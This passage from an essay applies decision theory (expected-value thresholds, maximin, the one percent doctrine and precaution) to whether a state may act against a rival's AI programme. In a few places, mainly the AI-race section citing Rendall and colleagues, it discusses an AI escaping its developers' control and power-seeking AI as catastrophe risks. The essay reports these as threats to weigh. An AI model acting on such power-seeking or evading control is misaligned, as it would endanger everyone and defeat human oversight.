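No evidence could justify the last measure, because a credence cannot exceed 1. Even if everyone knew the threat was real, the measure would do 60 units of harm to prevent 50.

The same threshold follows from comparing the two errors. The loss from a false alarm is H, and the net loss from missing a real threat is e × L − H, because acting would have prevented a loss of e × L but caused a loss of H. At the threshold, the odds that the threat is real equal the loss from a false alarm divided by the net loss from a missed threat. For the mildest measure in the table, those odds are 5 to 45, or one to nine, which is a credence of 0.10.

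Courts can use one standard for every crime if they assume that the ratio of harm between the two errors never changes. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a jury needs odds of guilt of ten to one to convict. That is a credence of 0.91, close to the judges' average of 0.90 for proof beyond reasonable doubt. The ratio is not constant for emergency measures, since a false alarm that delays a shipment of chips does far less harm than one that kills the workers on a night shift.

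Each measure therefore has its own threshold, and a mild measure can have a high one. A trade control that does 2 units of harm but prevents only 5 per cent of the loss has a threshold of 0.40, four times that of the measure with H = 5. At the illustrative credence of 0.048 for the whole emergency claim, a measure that prevents half of the loss passes only if it does less than 2.4 units of harm.

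A government should also compare each measure with the best alternative, not just with doing nothing. Posner did this in a worked example that the sociologist Kieran Healy quoted with disbelief in *Posner and Becker Comedy Gold* (2004). An enemy has a 0.5 probability of launching an attack that would cost 100. Waiting and spending 15 on defence cuts the expected loss from 50 to 20, for a total of 35. A preventive strike costs 5 and removes the danger completely, so Posner concluded that the strike was worth its cost. The conclusion follows only because he assumed that the strike would cost as little as 5 and was certain to work. If it removed half of the danger, an expected loss of 25 would remain, and any strike costing more than 10 would be worse than waiting and arming.

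The alternatives to an attack can matter more than the evidence of a threat. Suppose a state faces a possible loss of 100 units. Trade controls would do 2 units of harm and prevent 30 per cent of the loss, while an air raid would do 30 units of harm and prevent 50 per cent. Considered alone, the raid is justified if the probability of the threat is above 0.60. But compared with the controls, the raid does 28 more units of harm to prevent another 20 units of loss, which raises the threshold to 28 / 20, or 1.4. Since no probability can exceed 1, even a government that was certain of the threat should choose the controls. This comparison parallels Walzer's requirement that a state have no other way to avoid the evil.

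### Provocation, accidents and innocent people

So far H has been a single known number, but in practice it never is. One reason is that the rival can respond. Huntsman uses the Cuban missile crisis to show why a government must weigh the risk of acting as well as the risk of doing nothing. Soviet missiles in Cuba would have made an attack on the United States more severe even if they made it no more likely, which raised the risk of doing nothing. But he thinks an American air strike would probably have led to a global nuclear war, which would have been far worse than leaving the missiles there.

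Suppose the mildest measure in the first table also has a 5 per cent chance of starting a conflict with a harm of 100. That adds 5 to the expected harm and doubles the threshold to 0.20. A crash programme adds another danger, because a government that rushes may neglect safety and have an accident or lose control of its own system. If a catastrophe at home would be as bad as the rival's victory, each percentage point the programme adds to the probability of that catastrophe raises the threshold by 0.02.

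Many people also think that harming an innocent person is worse than failing to stop someone else from doing so. Huntsman holds that when neither person has forfeited protection, killing one is worse than letting the other die. In the spirit of Lazar's account, the formula can reflect this by multiplying the harm to innocent people by a weight. The table applies a weight of 3 to the original 5 units and leaves the other two additions unweighted.

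| What the government takes into account | Harm | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Direct harm only | 5 | 0.10 |
| A 5 per cent chance of a conflict costing 100 | 10 | 0.20 |
| Two extra percentage points of catastrophe at home | 7 | 0.14 |
| A weight of 3 on direct harm | 15 | 0.30 |
| All of these | 22 | 0.44 |

The weight of 3 is a judgement, and reasonable people might choose 1.5 or 10. The weight matters most for violent measures. The measure that does 30 units of harm has a threshold of 0.60 without the weight and 1.80 with it. Since a probability can't exceed 1, anyone who accepts the weight must reject that measure whatever the evidence. Other adjustments lower the threshold. A crash programme may produce useful medicines or software even if the threat was imaginary, and a government should subtract those benefits from the harm.

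A measure might also create the threat it was aimed at, if a rival with modest ambitions decides that it had better have a decisive capability after all. Let c be the probability that the measure turns a harmless rival into a dangerous one. The government should now act only if

p × e × L > H + (1 − p) × c × L

If c is 0.1 and the other numbers are the same as in the first example, the threshold rises from 0.10 to 0.25. The effect is larger when the original threat is unlikely, because the measure is then more likely to provoke a harmless rival. At a credence of 0.048, the measure would prevent an expected loss of 2.4 but create one of about 9.5.

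Healy (2004), in *Invading the Moon*, thought that Posner had missed this kind of problem altogether. Posner's method treats the enemy as passive, but a real enemy may foresee a preventive attack and strike first. A government can try to include that risk in c and H, but its estimates will depend on what the rival expects the government to do, and the rival has the same difficulty.

The threshold also depends on whose losses the government counts. Posner compared costs and benefits "to the nation". Chris Bertram, a political philosopher, objected in a comment under Healy's post that this would justify aggressive war, and even a nuclear attack by fanatics who cared little about their own survival. Suppose that 25 of the 30 units of harm from an air raid fall on foreigners. A government that counts only its own citizens will calculate a threshold of 0.10, so it could apply the formula correctly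 and still bomb a foreign city on weak evidence. A government that counts everybody will calculate a threshold of 0.60.

### The value of waiting

In another comment on the same post, a commenter called dsquared pointed out a basic finance mistake in Posner's example, which left out the value of being able to wait. A government that starts a war gives up the chance to start it later, perhaps on better terms or with better information. Firms face the same problem with any investment they cannot undo, and the lost option counts as a cost in capital budgeting textbooks.

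Take a measure with H = 20, e = 0.5 and L = 100, which has a threshold of 0.40, and a government whose credence is 0.5. Acting now has an expected gain of 0.5 × 50 − 20 = 5. But suppose a report in six months will settle whether the threat is real. If the government waits for the report and acts only if the threat is real, its expected gain is 0.5 × (50 − 20) = 15. It should therefore wait, even though its credence already exceeds the threshold.

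Waiting for the report can be worthwhile even if the report is imperfect. If it would identify 80 per cent of real threats and wrongly flag 20 per cent of harmless rivals, an alarming result would have a likelihood ratio of 4 and would raise the government's credence that the threat is real from 0.5 to 0.8. The government would get such a result half of the time, and the expected gain from waiting would be 10, still twice the gain from acting at once.

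Waiting does harm if the measure becomes less effective in the meantime. With the perfect report, waiting loses its advantage if e falls from 0.5 to 0.3 over the six months. If e instead stays at 0.5 until the opportunity vanishes altogether, waiting is better unless the chance that this happens before the report arrives exceeds two thirds. These figures depend on the example, but they show why "we may not get another chance" is not enough to justify acting now unless the chance of losing the opportunity is high or the expected information is poor.

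Huntsman illustrates a real last chance with a leaking ship in the Arctic whose captain refuses to turn back, so the crew can save themselves only by killing him. In one version, they will drown unless they return to port within five minutes. In another, the ship is sinking slowly, but port is 48 hours away and they must turn round within the hour. Huntsman argues that the two cases are morally alike because the deadline for the decision matters, not when the harm arrives. This seems right, and it is the strongest argument for acting against an AI programme before it has produced anything dangerous.

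A government that says it must act by a certain time needs evidence for that deadline as well as for the threat. A deadline also doesn't make the threat more likely. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had minutes to decide whether the report was real. He expected any real attack to involve far more missiles, and he correctly judged the report false.

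Time to deliberate can also change what a government wants to do. Huntsman notes that President Kennedy admitted he might have ordered an air strike on Cuba if he had not had days to deliberate in secret.

Waiting has value only if the government might learn something that could change its decision. Proof that the rival was about to succeed would raise the illustrative credence to 0.2. That could change the decision on a measure with a threshold of 0.10, but not on an air raid with a threshold of 0.60.

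### Tiny probabilities and enormous losses

The formula is most vulnerable when someone chooses a very large L. A government might say that losing its independence forever is a loss to every future generation, and that 100 units is absurdly low. If L is 10,000, the measure that does 60 units of harm, which no evidence could justify when L was 100, has a threshold of 0.012. If L is a million, its threshold is about one in 8,000. As L grows without limit, the threshold approaches zero, so the government needs almost no evidence to justify nearly any measure.

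Healy quotes a parody of this reasoning by a satirist, the Medium Lobster, who calculates that an invasion from the moon is extremely unlikely but would be so destructive that its expected cost is 1,500. Destroying the moon would cost only 1,000, including the damage from falling wreckage, so the satirist concludes that reason requires it. Healy adds that Posner's book *Catastrophe* considers scenarios of this kind, including superintelligent robots, and admits that pricing extremely unlikely disasters is essentially arbitrary.

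*Fanaticism* is philosophers' name for the view that any chance of a large enough prize, however tiny, is better than a guaranteed modest good. Russell's *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) also states the view for losses: however bad a guaranteed outcome is, a minute risk of some sufficiently terrible disaster is worse. A government that accepts a guaranteed loss H to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of a vast loss L relies on this second version.

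The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, accepts the conclusion. In his main example, $2,000 can either save one person from malaria for certain or fund research with a tiny chance of enabling infinitely many happy lives in the distant future. He thinks the research is better in expectation even if its chance of success is one in 10¹⁰⁰. This conflicts with his intuition, but he doubts that intuition is reliable here, citing experiments in which jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a one-in-a-hundred chance of a false match as on evidence with a one-in-a-million chance.

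Wilkinson also argues that rejecting fanaticism is worse than accepting it. People who reject it must turn down trades that look plainly attractive. They must either rank gambles of the same structure inconsistently or let absurdly small differences in probability decide their choices. Their rankings must depend on remote events that nobody can affect, such as events in ancient Egypt, and they must often refuse to rank options the way they already know they would if they learned more.

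*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows how a series of seemingly sensible trades can lead someone to give up a sure good for a tiny chance of an enormous one. A dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with a probability 0.1 per cent lower, and so on. Each trade looks worthwhile. The person makes 50,000 of them and dies that night, holding a ticket for an unimaginably long life that had less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

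The same series works for losses. A government would presumably rather suffer a small loss for certain than face a 0.999 probability of a loss ten times as large, and rather face that than a slightly lower probability of a loss a hundred times as large, and so on. If it accepts every step, it must prefer the certain loss to a negligible chance of an astronomical one. Beckstead and Thomas show that any theory must accept this result (recklessness), reject one of the steps (timidity), or deny that "worse than" carries over from one step to the next. They find all three hard to accept and timidity about losses especially implausible.

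One timid solution is to ignore very small probabilities. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in 1714, and several philosophers have revived it. In its simple form, the rule depends on how an analyst divides up the possibilities. A government that ignores anything below one in 5,000 will consider a one-in-1,000 threat, but will ignore the same threat if it is described as ten separate plots with a one-in-10,000 chance each. Beckstead and Thomas suggest a better version, which sets aside the best and worst outcomes, up to a fixed total probability, and uses them only to break ties. Even then, a trivial change in probability near the cut-off can outweigh any difference in the size of the loss.

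Ignoring small probabilities would resolve the moon example, but it would not help much in a debate about AI. Few people would set the cut-off anywhere near 0.048, which is about one in twenty. With a rival's AI, the enormous stakes create a problem even at probabilities that are far from tiny.

The government could instead put a ceiling on L, so that beyond some point no outcome counts as much worse. A leader who thinks nothing could be worse than defeat has implicitly set such a ceiling. This seemingly moderate approach can be dangerous. Suppose the ceiling is 100, domination by the rival counts as 99 and human extinction as 100. A measure with a 90 per cent chance of causing extinction and a 10 per cent chance of avoiding any loss has an expected loss of 90, so the government should prefer it to certain domination. Beckstead and Thomas warn in general terms that limits on how bad outcomes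 can get produce extreme risk-seeking.

A more useful reply is that the enormous number belongs on both sides of the comparison. If the measure has a probability a of causing a catastrophe as bad as the one it might prevent, its threshold becomes

p* = H / (e × L) + a / e

As L grows, the first term approaches zero and the second does not change. Suppose that bombing a nuclear power's data centres has a 3 per cent chance of causing such a catastrophe and a 50 per cent chance of stopping a real threat. The threshold then cannot fall below 0.06, however large L is, so the illustrative credence of 0.048 is too low to justify the raid. A hawk could answer that a war would be terrible but humanity would recover, while domination might be permanent. If the war were only a tenth as bad as domination, the minimum would fall to 0.006 and the same credence might be enough. Raising L does not settle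 this serious disagreement about how bad the two futures would be.

Someone who raises the loss L should also re-estimate its probability p. A rival gaining an economic advantage is fairly likely, but a rival ruling everyone forever is much less likely because more claims have to be true. Multiplying the credence for the first by the loss from the second gives a frightening expected loss that is too high for either outcome. If L is infinite, any credence above zero produces the same infinite expected loss, so a spy's report that cut the credence from 0.9 to 0.0001 would make no difference. Beckstead and Thomas call this sort of reasoning "infinity obsession" and show that recklessness leads to it under weak assumptions.

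Wilkinson's arguments, and Beckstead and Thomas's, are mainly about which gamble is better and leave open what a state may do to people to obtain it. Beckstead and Thomas say they are not committed to always choosing the best prospect, and some of their examples deliberately leave out rights violations. A government could therefore accept fanaticism about asteroid defence, where the cost is mostly money, and still refuse to kill technicians on a one-in-a-million suspicion. To do so, it would need something like Dipert's minimum standard of proof, which an expected value calculation does not supply.

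### When a credence is a range

Like Walzer, dsquared distrusted such figures, and teased Posner about his 0.5 by asking whether he meant that if the Nazis occupied the Sudetenland repeatedly, half of the occupations would end in war. Posner could have answered that a probability can measure confidence rather than frequency. But dsquared's other complaint, that a government can adjust the many subjective inputs until they support a war it has already chosen, is harder to answer. dsquared thought this was why the Nuremberg Principles outlawed preventive war.

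An honest analyst might offer only a range of probabilities. Raising or lowering all four steps of the illustrative chain by 0.2 gave totals from 0.0036 to 0.21. The air raid's threshold is 0.60, so it fails even at the top of that range. A measure that prevents half the loss and does 0.1 units of harm has a threshold of 0.002, so it passes even at the bottom. A threshold of 0.10 falls inside the range, so the calculation can't determine whether a measure with that threshold passes.

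The threshold is uncertain too. If H ranges from 3 to 8, e from 0.3 to 0.6 and L from 50 to 200, the threshold could be as low as 0.025 or as high as 0.53. Even so, a government can reject a measure at any credence if it would do more harm than it could prevent, or if a milder alternative would be better even if the threat were certain. For other measures, the government can calculate how high its credence would have to be to justify them, and require their advocates to defend that figure in front of people who know the evidence.

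Where the ranges overlap, a government needs another principle. In *Incompleteness and the precautionary principle*, the economist John Quiggin (2004) favours general rules against preventive war, because people know too little and tend to overestimate their own capabilities. He admits that people are also ignorant about the consequences of not fighting, but argues that this symmetry is only apparent and that the case for caution is strong. The formula partly supports him, since a government that overestimates its capabilities will set e too high. If it believes that sabotage would prevent half of the loss when the true share is a quarter, it will act at a credence of 0.10 when it should wait for 0.20. Others conclude from the same ignorance that a government should stop estimating probabilities and guard against the worst outcome it can imagine.

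## Worst-case reasoning and its rival worst cases

A government that distrusts every estimate of a rival's progress may try to decide without one by guarding against the worst that could happen. Politicians, decision theorists and environmental lawyers have each developed rules for doing this. People often treat these rules as one idea, but they can lead to opposite conclusions about the same measure.

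### The one percent doctrine

In November 2001 Dick Cheney, the US vice-president, learned that Osama bin Laden had met a former head of Pakistan's atomic energy commission a month before the September attacks. Cheney's advisers began to speculate about how likely the man was to have offered al-Qaeda help in getting a nuclear bomb. Jeremy Waldron, in a 2008 review for the London Review of Books, quotes Cheney's answer from a book by the journalist Ron Suskind. Cheney said that if there was a 1 per cent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda to build a weapon, "we have to treat it as a certainty in terms of our response".

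In the threshold formula, this amounts to replacing a p of 0.01 with a p of 1. Benjamin Friedman, then a doctoral student at MIT, illustrated the effect with insurance in *The Terrible 'Ifs'* (2008). Insurance against a 1 per cent chance of losing $10,000 is worth about $100, but someone who thinks the loss is certain will pay up to $10,000. A measure that would halve a loss of 100 units justifies at most 0.5 units of harm at a credence of 1 per cent, but nearly 50 under Cheney's doctrine.

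The doctrine responds to a real problem. An enemy who hides well can keep analysts from meeting any ordinary standard of proof for years, and a small chance of a huge loss can justify strong precautions. *Precaution Against Terrorism* (2006), by the terrorism scholar Jessica Stern and the law professor Jonathan Wiener, gives the example of a 1 per cent annual chance of an attack that kills 500,000 people, which amounts to 5,000 expected deaths a year. Stern and Wiener would add a "catastrophe premium", because people mind one mass disaster more than the same number of separate deaths. A government that waited for evidence that the Pakistani scientist was probably guilty before questioning him would be making a serious mistake. But an expected value calculation also justifies questioning him, without assuming that he is guilty.

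The pretence matters when there are many small possibilities. Suppose a government knows that its rival has one secret AI laboratory, equally likely to be at any of a hundred sites. Each site has a 1 per cent chance of being the laboratory, so under the doctrine the government would treat all hundred as the laboratory, although it knows that 99 are not. Waldron describes a similar real case from 2003, when American officials suspected that al-Qaeda was hiding map coordinates in digital photographs, and soldiers repeatedly filled Grand Central Station in New York because of messages that turned out to mean almost nothing.

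Waldron also shows how the doctrine removes the conditions from an argument. Some people would allow torture if officials knew that a nuclear bomb was about to go off, that their prisoner knew where it was, and that they could reach it in time. Someone who treats a slight chance of all this as a certainty no longer needs to know any of it. In the four-step argument about a rival's AI, the doctrine would likewise treat the illustrative credence of 0.048 as 1, and new evidence that cut the figure to 0.015 would make no difference.

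### Maximin

The *maximin* rule uses no probabilities. The government finds the worst possible outcome of each option and chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Unlike Cheney's doctrine, maximin applies to every option, so the government must consider the worst outcome of acting as well as of waiting.

Maximin is less aggressive than its reputation suggests. Suppose a trade control does 2 units of harm and is sure to reduce a loss of 100 to 70. Its worst outcome is a loss of 72, so maximin favours it over waiting, which risks the full 100. If the control instead has a 30 per cent chance of preventing the whole loss, its worst outcome is 102, because it may fail and still do its own harm. Maximin then favours waiting, even though the two controls have the same expected value.

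The economist John Harsanyi gave a well-known example of how maximin goes wrong. Someone with a dull job in New York gets a much better job offer in Chicago but would have to fly there. The plane might crash, so maximin requires staying in New York. Defenders of the rule therefore apply it only in special circumstances, and their argument for those is good. If nobody can estimate the odds, and one option guarantees a tolerable result, a government should not gamble its citizens' lives for something better.

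### A range of probabilities

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a milder rule in 1989. A government using it begins with a set of probabilities that it considers plausible. It calculates each option's expected cost under every probability in the set, and judges the option by the highest result:

choose the option with the lowest value of max E_p(cost), where p ranges over the plausible set

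The rule reduces to expected value when the set contains a single probability, and to maximin when it contains every possible probability. Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, calls the version with a set of probabilities "Γ-maximin" and lists it separately from maximin.

The rule explains a preference that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. No single probability can justify this, since red and black cannot both make up less than half of the second urn. But someone who thinks that each colour's share of the second urn could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 can value a bet that pays $100 on either colour at $40, the lowest expected value in the range, compared with $50 for the same bet on the first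 urn.

For a rival's AI, the illustrative credences ranged from 0.0036 to 0.21. If a measure does 5 units of harm and halves a loss of 100, then at the central credence of 0.048 the expected loss is 7.4 from acting and 4.8 from waiting, so the government should wait. At the top of the range, the expected loss is 15.5 from acting and 21 from waiting, so under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule the government should act. But if it also cannot rule out a 10 per cent chance that the measure will turn a harmless rival into a dangerous one, the highest expected loss from acting rises to 23.4. That exceeds the 21 from waiting, so the government should wait.

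The rule makes ignorance explicit, and it takes evidence into account because better intelligence narrows the range. Its weakness is that someone has to choose the range. An official will get a recommendation to act by widening it only for the threat, or to wait by widening it only for the side effects.

### The precautionary principle

The *precautionary principle* comes from environmental law and is mainly about proof. The 1992 Rio Declaration held that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Stronger versions also shift the burden of proof, so a company must show that its chemical is safe before selling it. This is often reasonable, because the company usually knows the most about the chemical and profits from it, and proof of irreversible harm may come too late to be useful.

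Stern and Wiener argue that the US National Security Strategy of 2002 applied the strong version to war. President Bush said the country could not wait for threats to materialise fully, and his government insisted that Iraq prove it had no banned weapons. Stern and Wiener also note that the usual political sides had changed places, since the American right tends to support precaution against foreign enemies but oppose it for pollution, while the left tends to do the reverse.

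The burden of proof is much harder to shift onto a foreign government than onto a chemical company. Stern and Wiener point out that if Saddam Hussein had disclosed some weapons, he would have aroused suspicion that he was hiding more, and if he had denied having any, people would have accused him of stonewalling. A state that opened ten data centres to foreign inspectors would face the same suspicion that it was hiding others.

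The principle also gives little help in choosing between dangers. Stewart reports the philosopher Martin Peterson's argument that it becomes incoherent as a decision rule once stated precisely. Friedman, following the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, similarly argues that the strong version, taken literally, would forbid both action and inaction, because both carry risks. The Rio wording largely escapes this objection because it only removes one excuse for delay and still requires measures to be cost-effective.

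### Testing the conditions for maximin

In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to identify the cases in which maximin is reasonable. He took three conditions from John Rawls, who had used maximin in his theory of justice, and added a fourth. The decision-makers must lack reliable probabilities. They must care relatively little about what they could gain above the minimum that maximin secures. The options they reject must have outcomes they could not accept. The fourth condition is that the outcomes they consider must be realistic.

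A government worried about a rival's AI comes close to meeting maximin's condition about probabilities. It may have decent evidence of how many chips the rival owns, but it has little basis for estimating how likely the resulting AI is to be decisive. Still, the government does not need maximin to judge a measure that is justified at every plausible probability, or at none.

The threat also seems realistic enough to consider. The political scientist James Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence we cannot yet conceive of. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reply in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare has become a real danger. This is a fair answer to anyone who dismisses the subject, but it doesn't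 show that any particular government is close to dominating the rest.

Whether the other two conditions hold depends on the measure. A government gives up little by improving security at its own laboratories, which is inexpensive and leaves most of what people value intact. An air raid on a nuclear power risks peace and trade, which people care about a great deal, and it doesn't guarantee a tolerable minimum, because its own worst outcome is nuclear war. Gardiner's conditions therefore support some inexpensive precautions against a rival's AI, but not such a raid.

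Sunstein's *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007) reaches a similar result by a different argument. It defends several versions of a precautionary principle for catastrophic harms. The weakest requires a government to consider the expected value of a catastrophe even when the catastrophe is very unlikely. A stronger version adds a margin of safety, which the government buys as people buy insurance. Sunstein considers maximin only where nobody can assign probabilities, and even there he wants to know what burdens and dangers the precaution creates. A state could defend export controls or a larger intelligence budget on these terms, but to defend a raid, it would have to show that the raid itself was unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

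### The response has worst cases too

The main objection to the one percent doctrine, which Waldron takes from Sunstein, is that it neglects the downsides of the response. Sunstein calls the dangers that a precaution creates or increases "substitute risks". Waldron's example is Iraq, where an invasion meant to remove a possible threat led to tens or hundreds of thousands of deaths, a civil war and a long occupation. The invasion also left the United States unable to use its army against the next one percent threat.

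The planners of that war imagined a nuclear attack if they waited, but they didn't consider the worst case if they invaded, expecting a quick victory. Stern and Wiener recall that Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, predicted in February 2003 that the war would last between six days and six months. By June 2005 he said the insurgency might last up to twelve years. A pessimistic forecast was available before the invasion, when the economist William Nordhaus estimated that the war could cost from about $100 billion to nearly $2 trillion over a decade.

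Stern and Wiener argue that certainty about a threat is neither necessary nor sufficient to justify a measure against it, and that people are wrong to ask only whether the threat is real. They also observe that attacking Iraq would have been more dangerous if the case for war had been true, because a regime that had the alleged weapons and was willing to share them could have given them to terrorists as the invaders approached.

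The same may hold for a strike on a rival's AI programme. A rival with nothing special in its data centres would lose some buildings. A rival on the verge of decisive capability might rush an untested system into use, or copy it to places that bombs could not reach. The simple formula missed this, because it assumed that a measure does the same harm H whether or not the threat is real. If H₁ is the harm when the threat is real and H₀ the harm when it is not, the government should act only if

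p × (e × L − H₁) > (1 − p) × H₀

Suppose that the measure halves a loss of 100, as before, but does 5 units of harm if the rival is harmless and 30 if it is dangerous. The threshold rises from 0.10 to 0.20. If H₁, the harm done when the rival is dangerous, exceeds the 50 units of loss the measure prevents, no amount of evidence can justify the measure.

Other governments would also treat the strike as a precedent. Stern and Wiener quote a United Nations panel that warned in 2004 against permitting preventive war by a single state: "Allowing one to so act is to allow all." After a false alarm, allies may also not believe the next warning, even if it is true.

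Supporters of quick action complain that this analysis causes paralysis. Stern and Wiener reply that officials can do much of it beforehand, for several possible situations, and update it when one arises. They also note that the American and British governments spent months on diplomacy before invading Iraq, so they had time to think about the consequences. They accept that analysis should stop when the harm from delay exceeds the benefit of better decisions.

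### Three catastrophes in an AI race

Rendall and colleagues apply this reasoning to a race for superintelligence between the United States and China, and name three dangers. A state that races may still lose to its rival. It may also cause a war, by speeding up the automation of weapons and making each side unsure of the balance of power. And it may lose control of its own AI, because a race leaves less time for safety research and rewards whoever takes the fewest precautions.

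They doubt that either country would lightly attack the other. Both have nuclear weapons, cyberattacks might not be enough, and leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they think a state might accept the risk of nuclear war, as the United States did over Cuba in 1962, if its rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. The evidence that made a claim of emergency more credible would then also make war more likely.

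A government that applied maximin to these dangers would have no basis for choosing between its options, because the worst outcome of each is human extinction. If it races, its own AI might escape control and kill everyone. If it holds back, the rival's AI might do the same. If it bombs the rival's data centres, some other laboratory might eventually build an AI that kills everyone.

The government could break the tie by considering only the catastrophe most closely linked to each option: domination by the rival if it holds back, loss of control if it races, and nuclear war if it strikes. Under maximin, it would then choose the option whose catastrophe it thinks least bad.

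| Catastrophes, from worst to least bad | What maximin recommends |
|---|---|
| Loss of control, nuclear war, domination | Hold back |
| Domination, loss of control, nuclear war | Strike |
| Nuclear war, domination, loss of control | Race |

The last ranking looks strange, but someone who expected a superintelligence to be wiser and kinder than any government might hold it. The second ranking resembles the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who fear that officials with this view would accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind.

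The ranking also depends on who does it. Waldron complains that Sunstein gives too little attention to how the burdens of precaution fall on different people and countries, and the complaint applies here. For Washington or Beijing, domination by the other might be the worst outcome. Someone in Brazil or Kenya might care much less which of them dominated, but would share fully in a nuclear winter or in extinction. A government that counted those people's interests would have more reason to rank domination below the other two.

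Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that racing is the safer option because a country with a comfortable lead can use part of it to make its AI safe. If he is right, racing reduces two of the three dangers. Rendall and colleagues reply that his plan works only if China does not attack while the United States pulls ahead and the American government cares about safety once it has won. They see little sign of such concern in the current administration. Their reply weakens Aschenbrenner's case considerably, but it depends on how likely various events are, which maximin does not take into account.

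Rendall and colleagues sometimes reason from the worst case themselves. They say even someone who thinks warnings about loss of control are probably unfounded would be foolish to ignore them, and a hawk could say the same about warnings of a Chinese victory. But they don't need this step to make their argument. In a 2023 survey they cite, 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043. That is not yet an estimate of catastrophe, but it puts the danger well above the level at which a government would need a worst-case rule to take notice.

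### The defenders' reply

Defenders of precaution answer that it should not be applied to every imaginable disaster. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster describes several versions of this limit, including Henry Shue's "anti-paranoia requirement" and Gardiner's restriction to realistic outcomes. Like a cut-off for tiny probabilities, such a limit excludes little in the AI case, since nuclear retaliation after an attack on a nuclear power is realistic. It also reintroduces probability, because the government must judge which outcomes are likely enough to consider.

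A second reply is to stop considering only the worst case. In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), Lara Buchak distinguishes *ambiguity aversion*, a dislike of not knowing the probabilities, from *risk avoidance*, which gives worse outcomes extra weight even when the probabilities are known. She considers risk avoidance the better foundation for the precautionary principle, and she shows how either can support paying more attention to worse outcomes without ignoring the rest.

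Her approach can make a real difference to mild measures. Suppose a government gives catastrophes twice their ordinary weight. The measure that does 5 units of harm and halves a loss of 100 now has a threshold of 0.05 instead of 0.10. But if a measure has a probability a of causing an equally bad catastrophe, the government must double the weight of that one too. The threshold becomes

p* = H / (2 × e × L) + a / e

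The second term is still 0.06 for a raid with a 3 per cent chance of causing such a catastrophe and a 50 per cent chance of stopping the threat. Extra caution makes it easier to justify measures whose harm is modest and certain, but it does not justify ignoring the risk that a measure will itself cause a catastrophe.

Precaution may also work better as a set of habits than as a formula. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes Gardiner's claim that one core principle captures people's intuitions, and argues that several practices from navigation match them better. A captain in fog slows down, posts a lookout and sounds the horn, without first calculating the worst possible collision. For AI, the closest equivalents are measures that reduce several dangers at once. Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing methods for keeping AI under control, as the United States shared information with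 the Soviet Union about devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Neither state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. Some safety methods might also help a rival build stronger AI, so sharing them carries some risk, though much less than bombing.

### The three approaches compared

The comparison below uses the trade controls and the air raid from the expected value calculations, with a possible loss of 100 units. The controls do 2 units of harm and reduce the loss by 30 per cent, so their threshold is about 0.07. The raid does 30 units of harm, halves the loss, and has a 3 per cent chance of starting a war that would do another 100 units of harm, so its threshold is 0.66. The fixed standard is clear and convincing evidence, or 0.75. A balance-of-probabilities standard would permit both measures at a credence of 0.6.

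The one percent doctrine permits the raid if the government treats only the rival's threat as certain. A government that applied the doctrine evenly would have to treat the 3 per cent chance of war as certain too, and would reject the raid. Maximin also rejects the raid, because its worst outcome is 180 units, against 100 for waiting. But if the government thought the war only a tenth as bad, the raid's worst outcome would be 90 units, and it would order the raid. Neither rule's answer varies across the credences in the table, so better intelligence about the threat could not change it.

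| Approach | Measure | Credence 1% | Credence 10% | Credence 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed standard of 0.75 | Trade controls | No | No | No |
| Fixed standard of 0.75 | Air raid | No | No | No |
| Expected value | Trade controls | No | Yes | Yes |
| Expected value | Air raid | No | No | No, narrowly |
| One percent doctrine | Trade controls | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One percent doctrine | Air raid | Yes, if applied only to the rival | Yes, if applied only to the rival | Yes, if applied only to the rival |
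| Maximin | Trade controls | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Maximin | Air raid | Depends how bad war is | Depends how bad war is | Depends how bad war is |

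## Game models of states that cannot see each other's progress

In the calculations so far, a government estimates the probability of a threat that its own policy does not affect. But a rival that knows how much evidence the government needs before attacking can take this into account when deciding whether to start a secret programme, so the probability depends partly on the government's policy. Game theorists study such problems by looking for an *equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player would gain by changing only its own strategy.

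### Attacking on suspicion

*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) models a rival considering a military investment and a government that could attack first to prevent it. If the government could see every investment, there would be peace, because the rival would know that investing meant war. If the rival can hide its work, it may hope to present the government with a finished weapon. The government knows this, and may attack without conclusive evidence.

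Suppose the investment costs the rival k and would shift G units of power to it from the government. The government detects the investment with probability d, and a war would leave the government H units worse off than a peaceful bargain. The rival is tempted to invest in secret if (1 − d) × G is greater than k. If G is also greater than H, neither side can settle on a fixed policy. The rival would be tempted to invest if the government never attacked on mere suspicion, but if the government always attacked on suspicion, the rival would gain nothing by investing, and the government would then have no reason to attack. In equilibrium, the rival sometimes invests, and the government sometimes attacks when it has detected nothing.

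The government is willing to mix its responses in this way only if its credence after detecting nothing is exactly H / G. This is the threshold from the expected value calculations, with G in place of e × L, but here the rival's choices bring the credence to the threshold, whatever its value. The table applies Debs and Monteiro's formulas to an investment that costs 5 and shifts 50 units.

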